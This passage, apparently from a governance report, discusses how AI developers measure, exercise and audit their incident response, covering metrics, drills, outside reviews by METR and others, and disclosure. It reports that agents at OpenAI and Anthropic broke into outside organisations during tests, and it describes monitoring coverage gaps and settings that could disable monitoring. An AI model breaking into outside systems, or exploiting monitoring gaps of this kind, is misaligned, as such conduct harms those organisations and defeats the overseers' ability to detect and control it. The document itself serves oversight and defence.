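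| Time to containment | From the start of the harmful activity to its end | How the company checked that it had ended |
| Share first noticed by outsiders | Incidents that an outsider reported, or prompted the company to look for, divided by all incidents | The number of outside reports |
| Share of systems monitored | Model activity that a working monitor covers, divided by all model activity | A list of the systems without a monitor |
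| False-alarm rate | Alerts that investigators closed as harmless, divided by all alerts they investigated | A second look at a sample of closed alerts |
| Time to answer an outside report | From arrival to a person's first useful reply, and to the fix | The five slowest cases |

Time to recognition depends heavily on which event it is measured from. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's time was 55 days from the first sighting of the message board, 23 from the scanning alert on 27 June, nine from the breach and one from the alert on 19 July. Better detection can also lengthen a company's average time, because the average leaves out incidents the company never finds. When Anthropic found its January incident in August, it added a delay of about seven months to its record.

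Time to containment has the same problem, because it depends on the start date chosen. Anthropic learned that contractors had reached Mythos Preview and cut them off within 90 minutes, but their route to its models had been open for several weeks. The 90 minutes reflects the speed of the response, while the longer period reflects the quality of the monitoring. The end date can also change, as it did when OpenAI found another version of its quarantined model still running.

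The share of incidents that outsiders notice first should fall as monitoring improves, but it also falls if a company makes its reporting form harder to use. Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic's own staff found the break-ins that came from its tests, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to look, so these break-ins would fall under outside discoveries in the table.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that outside researchers estimated the system could cover 75% to 94% of the work done inside OpenAI by agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. They also found two settings that could switch monitoring off for new agents. The uncovered work may matter more than its share suggests, because it could include the riskiest tasks. OpenAI concluded in August that safeguards it uses in production would have detected the Hugging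 Face attack, which began in a research environment.

When an investigator wrongly closes a real alert, it is counted as a false alarm, as could have happened with the scanning alert of 27 June. Engineers can lower the false alarm rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more real incidents.

An automatic email can cut the time to answer an outside report to a few seconds. In the xAI case, the important figure was the 59 days that the leaked key kept working after the first alert. A median could easily obscure such a long delay.

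The number of recorded incidents is probably the most misleading figure. Suppose a developer has 40 incidents in one year and detects half of them, then has 60 the next year and detects a quarter. Its records show a fall from 20 to 15, although the true number has risen by half. The developer can estimate its detection rate by planting harmless fake incidents. If its teams detect 5 of 20 fakes, the rate is about 25%, and 15 recorded incidents imply about 60 real ones. But with so few fakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, which means about 30 to 170 incidents. Real incidents may also be harder to detect than fakes.

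### Exercises and pass marks

Exercises are especially useful for teams that have had few real emergencies. The pass marks below are suggestions, and each company should set its own before an exercise begins so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident for two or three hours. The organiser should give different teams different facts, because OpenAI's staff received their warnings that way. For example, researchers might learn that agents have been leaving one another notes, while the on-call engineer learns only that a server has crashed. To pass, the group should connect the two facts within 30 minutes of getting the second, and everyone should name the same incident lead when asked separately. Someone should also phone a person who can stop the run, and that person should answer even at night. The exercise doesn't test whether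 the software works.

To stage a theft of dummy weights, engineers create a file of random numbers with the size, format and labels of real weights, and store it where the real weights are kept. A tester with an ordinary researcher's access then tries to copy it to outside storage that the company controls, once at full speed and once in small pieces over a week. The teams pass if the transfer stops before 5% of the file has left and investigators identify the right account within four hours of the first alert. Only automatic blocking is likely to pass the fast test, because copying 5% of a two-terabyte file at 10 gigabits per second takes 80 seconds. The head of security and a lawyer should know about the exercise, so that nobody suspends the tester or calls the FBI.

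To test the public reporting channel, the company has an outsider report a leaked key on a Saturday. The key gives access only to a decoy model. The teams pass if a person replies within 24 hours, someone revokes the key within an hour of reading the report, and the abuse team checks who has used it. They fail if the outsider has to submit the same facts twice. In a harder version, the outsider writes to an ordinary engineer, as GitGuardian first did at xAI, and the engineer has to forward the message that day.

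One pass is weak evidence, so the company should repeat the exercises without warning, and make them harder if the teams always pass.

### What published comparisons show

People outside a company can rarely see exercise results, so they must rely mostly on published policies. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed 11 developers' published safety and security frameworks and marked eight kinds of monitoring practice as explicit, absent or ambiguous. About half of the policies described a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents. Six companies explicitly offered a reporting channel, and four had an explicit way for staff to escalate concerns. OpenAI and Cohere mentioned incident response plans but gave no operational details.

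The marks are only a rough guide. The review rates xAI's bug bounty as ambiguous, although its own summary says xAI has one. It credits Magic, a smaller developer, with a bounty, but the summary mentions only a form for reporting flaws. Sidhu and colleagues caution that public frameworks don't show everything a company does internally. They also looked only at monitoring after a model's release, so they left out the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations.

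The Future of Life Institute used public documents and a survey of the companies. In the survey, Z.ai said that in the past year it had run at least one full live emergency drill and successfully tested a full model rollback. It also said it could roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours and had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. OpenAI said it had response leads, escalation thresholds and on-call rotations, and cited its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering.

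The GPT-4o rollback was public, but outsiders can't easily check the other answers. OpenAI gave its answer before the summer of 2026, when important warnings failed to reach the people leading its response. The answer may still have been accurate, since a company can have escalation thresholds that don't work. An auditor could test Z.ai's claims by asking for the drill's timeline and a list of what went wrong.

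### What outside reviewers can see

Reviewers who work inside a company can check such claims directly, but the company has a lot of influence over the terms they work under. The table compares four recent reviews.

| Review | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the Hugging Face attack | Three people, six days at OpenAI | Records of the agents' behaviour | Public report, from which OpenAI could remove non-public information |
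| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring | Two people, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Private 61-page report and a broad public summary that OpenAI could redact |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |

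The Hugging Face investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, according to Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower window, from 7 July. Both windows end before OpenAI realised what its agents had done, so the investigation couldn't measure how quickly the company recognised or contained the attack.

In the review of OpenAI's monitoring, company staff accompanied the two researchers, who used OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, unlike in some earlier reviews, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. According to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. Readers therefore can't tell whether the missing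 findings concern a trade secret or an embarrassing weakness. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this, so the terms of future reviews should include a return visit.

Anthropic's terms are better for readers. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can also now look around and talk to staff, so it no longer has to know what to ask for. For an earlier review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, it had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

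CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The first two exclusions would make it hard for METR to judge the abuse and insider risk teams. Without customers' conversations, it can't check whether bans were fair, and it may not see insider investigations that lawyers directed. The exclusion of model architecture covers the kind of design change that worried the researchers OpenAI dismissed.

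SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that also evaluates for Anthropic, has more restrictive terms. It does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic still chooses them, and a reviewer that wants to be chosen again has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison is weak on this point because the regulator, not the bank, assigns the examiners.

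METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models involved and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews matter more since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders.

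### Internal audit and the Illinois requirement

Internal auditors, who check other departments' work and report directly to the board, could examine much of what METR can't see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes audits of models, the systems around them, and how the company makes decisions. The system audits are the most useful for judging response teams, because they test whether logs record the right events and whether staff can contain an incident under real conditions. Auditors need to run these tests as well as read policies. Equifax, a US credit bureau, had documented risk and incident procedures before its 2017 breach but had left known flaws unpatched.

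Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. The chief auditor can keep the most sensitive records inside the company, while the specialists supply skills and some independence. Engineers who move into audit should wait before reviewing controls they helped design.

A yearly audit may be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite a major model release roughly every 110 days, or about three between annual audits. They suggest quicker, narrower reviews after an incident, which take six to eight weeks. More frequent full audits would give fresher results but take time from the people who respond to incidents.

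The main weakness of internal audit is that the company can keep a bad result to itself. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. A company will find it harder to drop a legally required audit after an unfavourable report, and an outside auditor is less likely to fear for a job or promotion. But an outsider needs time to learn how the company works and may miss problems an employee would recognise. The value of the Illinois audits will depend partly on who chooses the auditor, whether the auditor can run unannounced exercises, and who reads the full report.

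Audits also need to be backed by enforcement. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found more frequent security gaps where elements such as verification or enforcement were weak. Their strictest proposal for AI combines audits with inspections, government penetration tests and protected whistleblower reports. They expect it to provide the most security and cost developers the most.

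Auditors will also need better methods. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems as the seventh most important priority in AI security. In the meantime, an outside auditor could repeat a few of the internal auditor's tests and check that the board saw the original results.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this material confidential. A thief could use a list of unmonitored systems, and a published insider case could identify an innocent employee. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that details of safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them. Reviewers can also become targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems,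 though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The case for openness is that outsiders find flaws a company has missed, and that the public otherwise has to trust reviewers the company chose. People can also check later claims against published figures. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to trusted reviewers and regulators.

For response teams, the summary could include the six measures with their definitions, the results of exercises, and the number of redactions in each outside review, with a reason for each redaction. These would reveal little to an attacker. Detection rules and suspects' names should stay private, as should flaws the company has not yet fixed. A company that has to publish its figures may be tempted to record fewer incidents, so a reviewer should compare the published count with the original case files.
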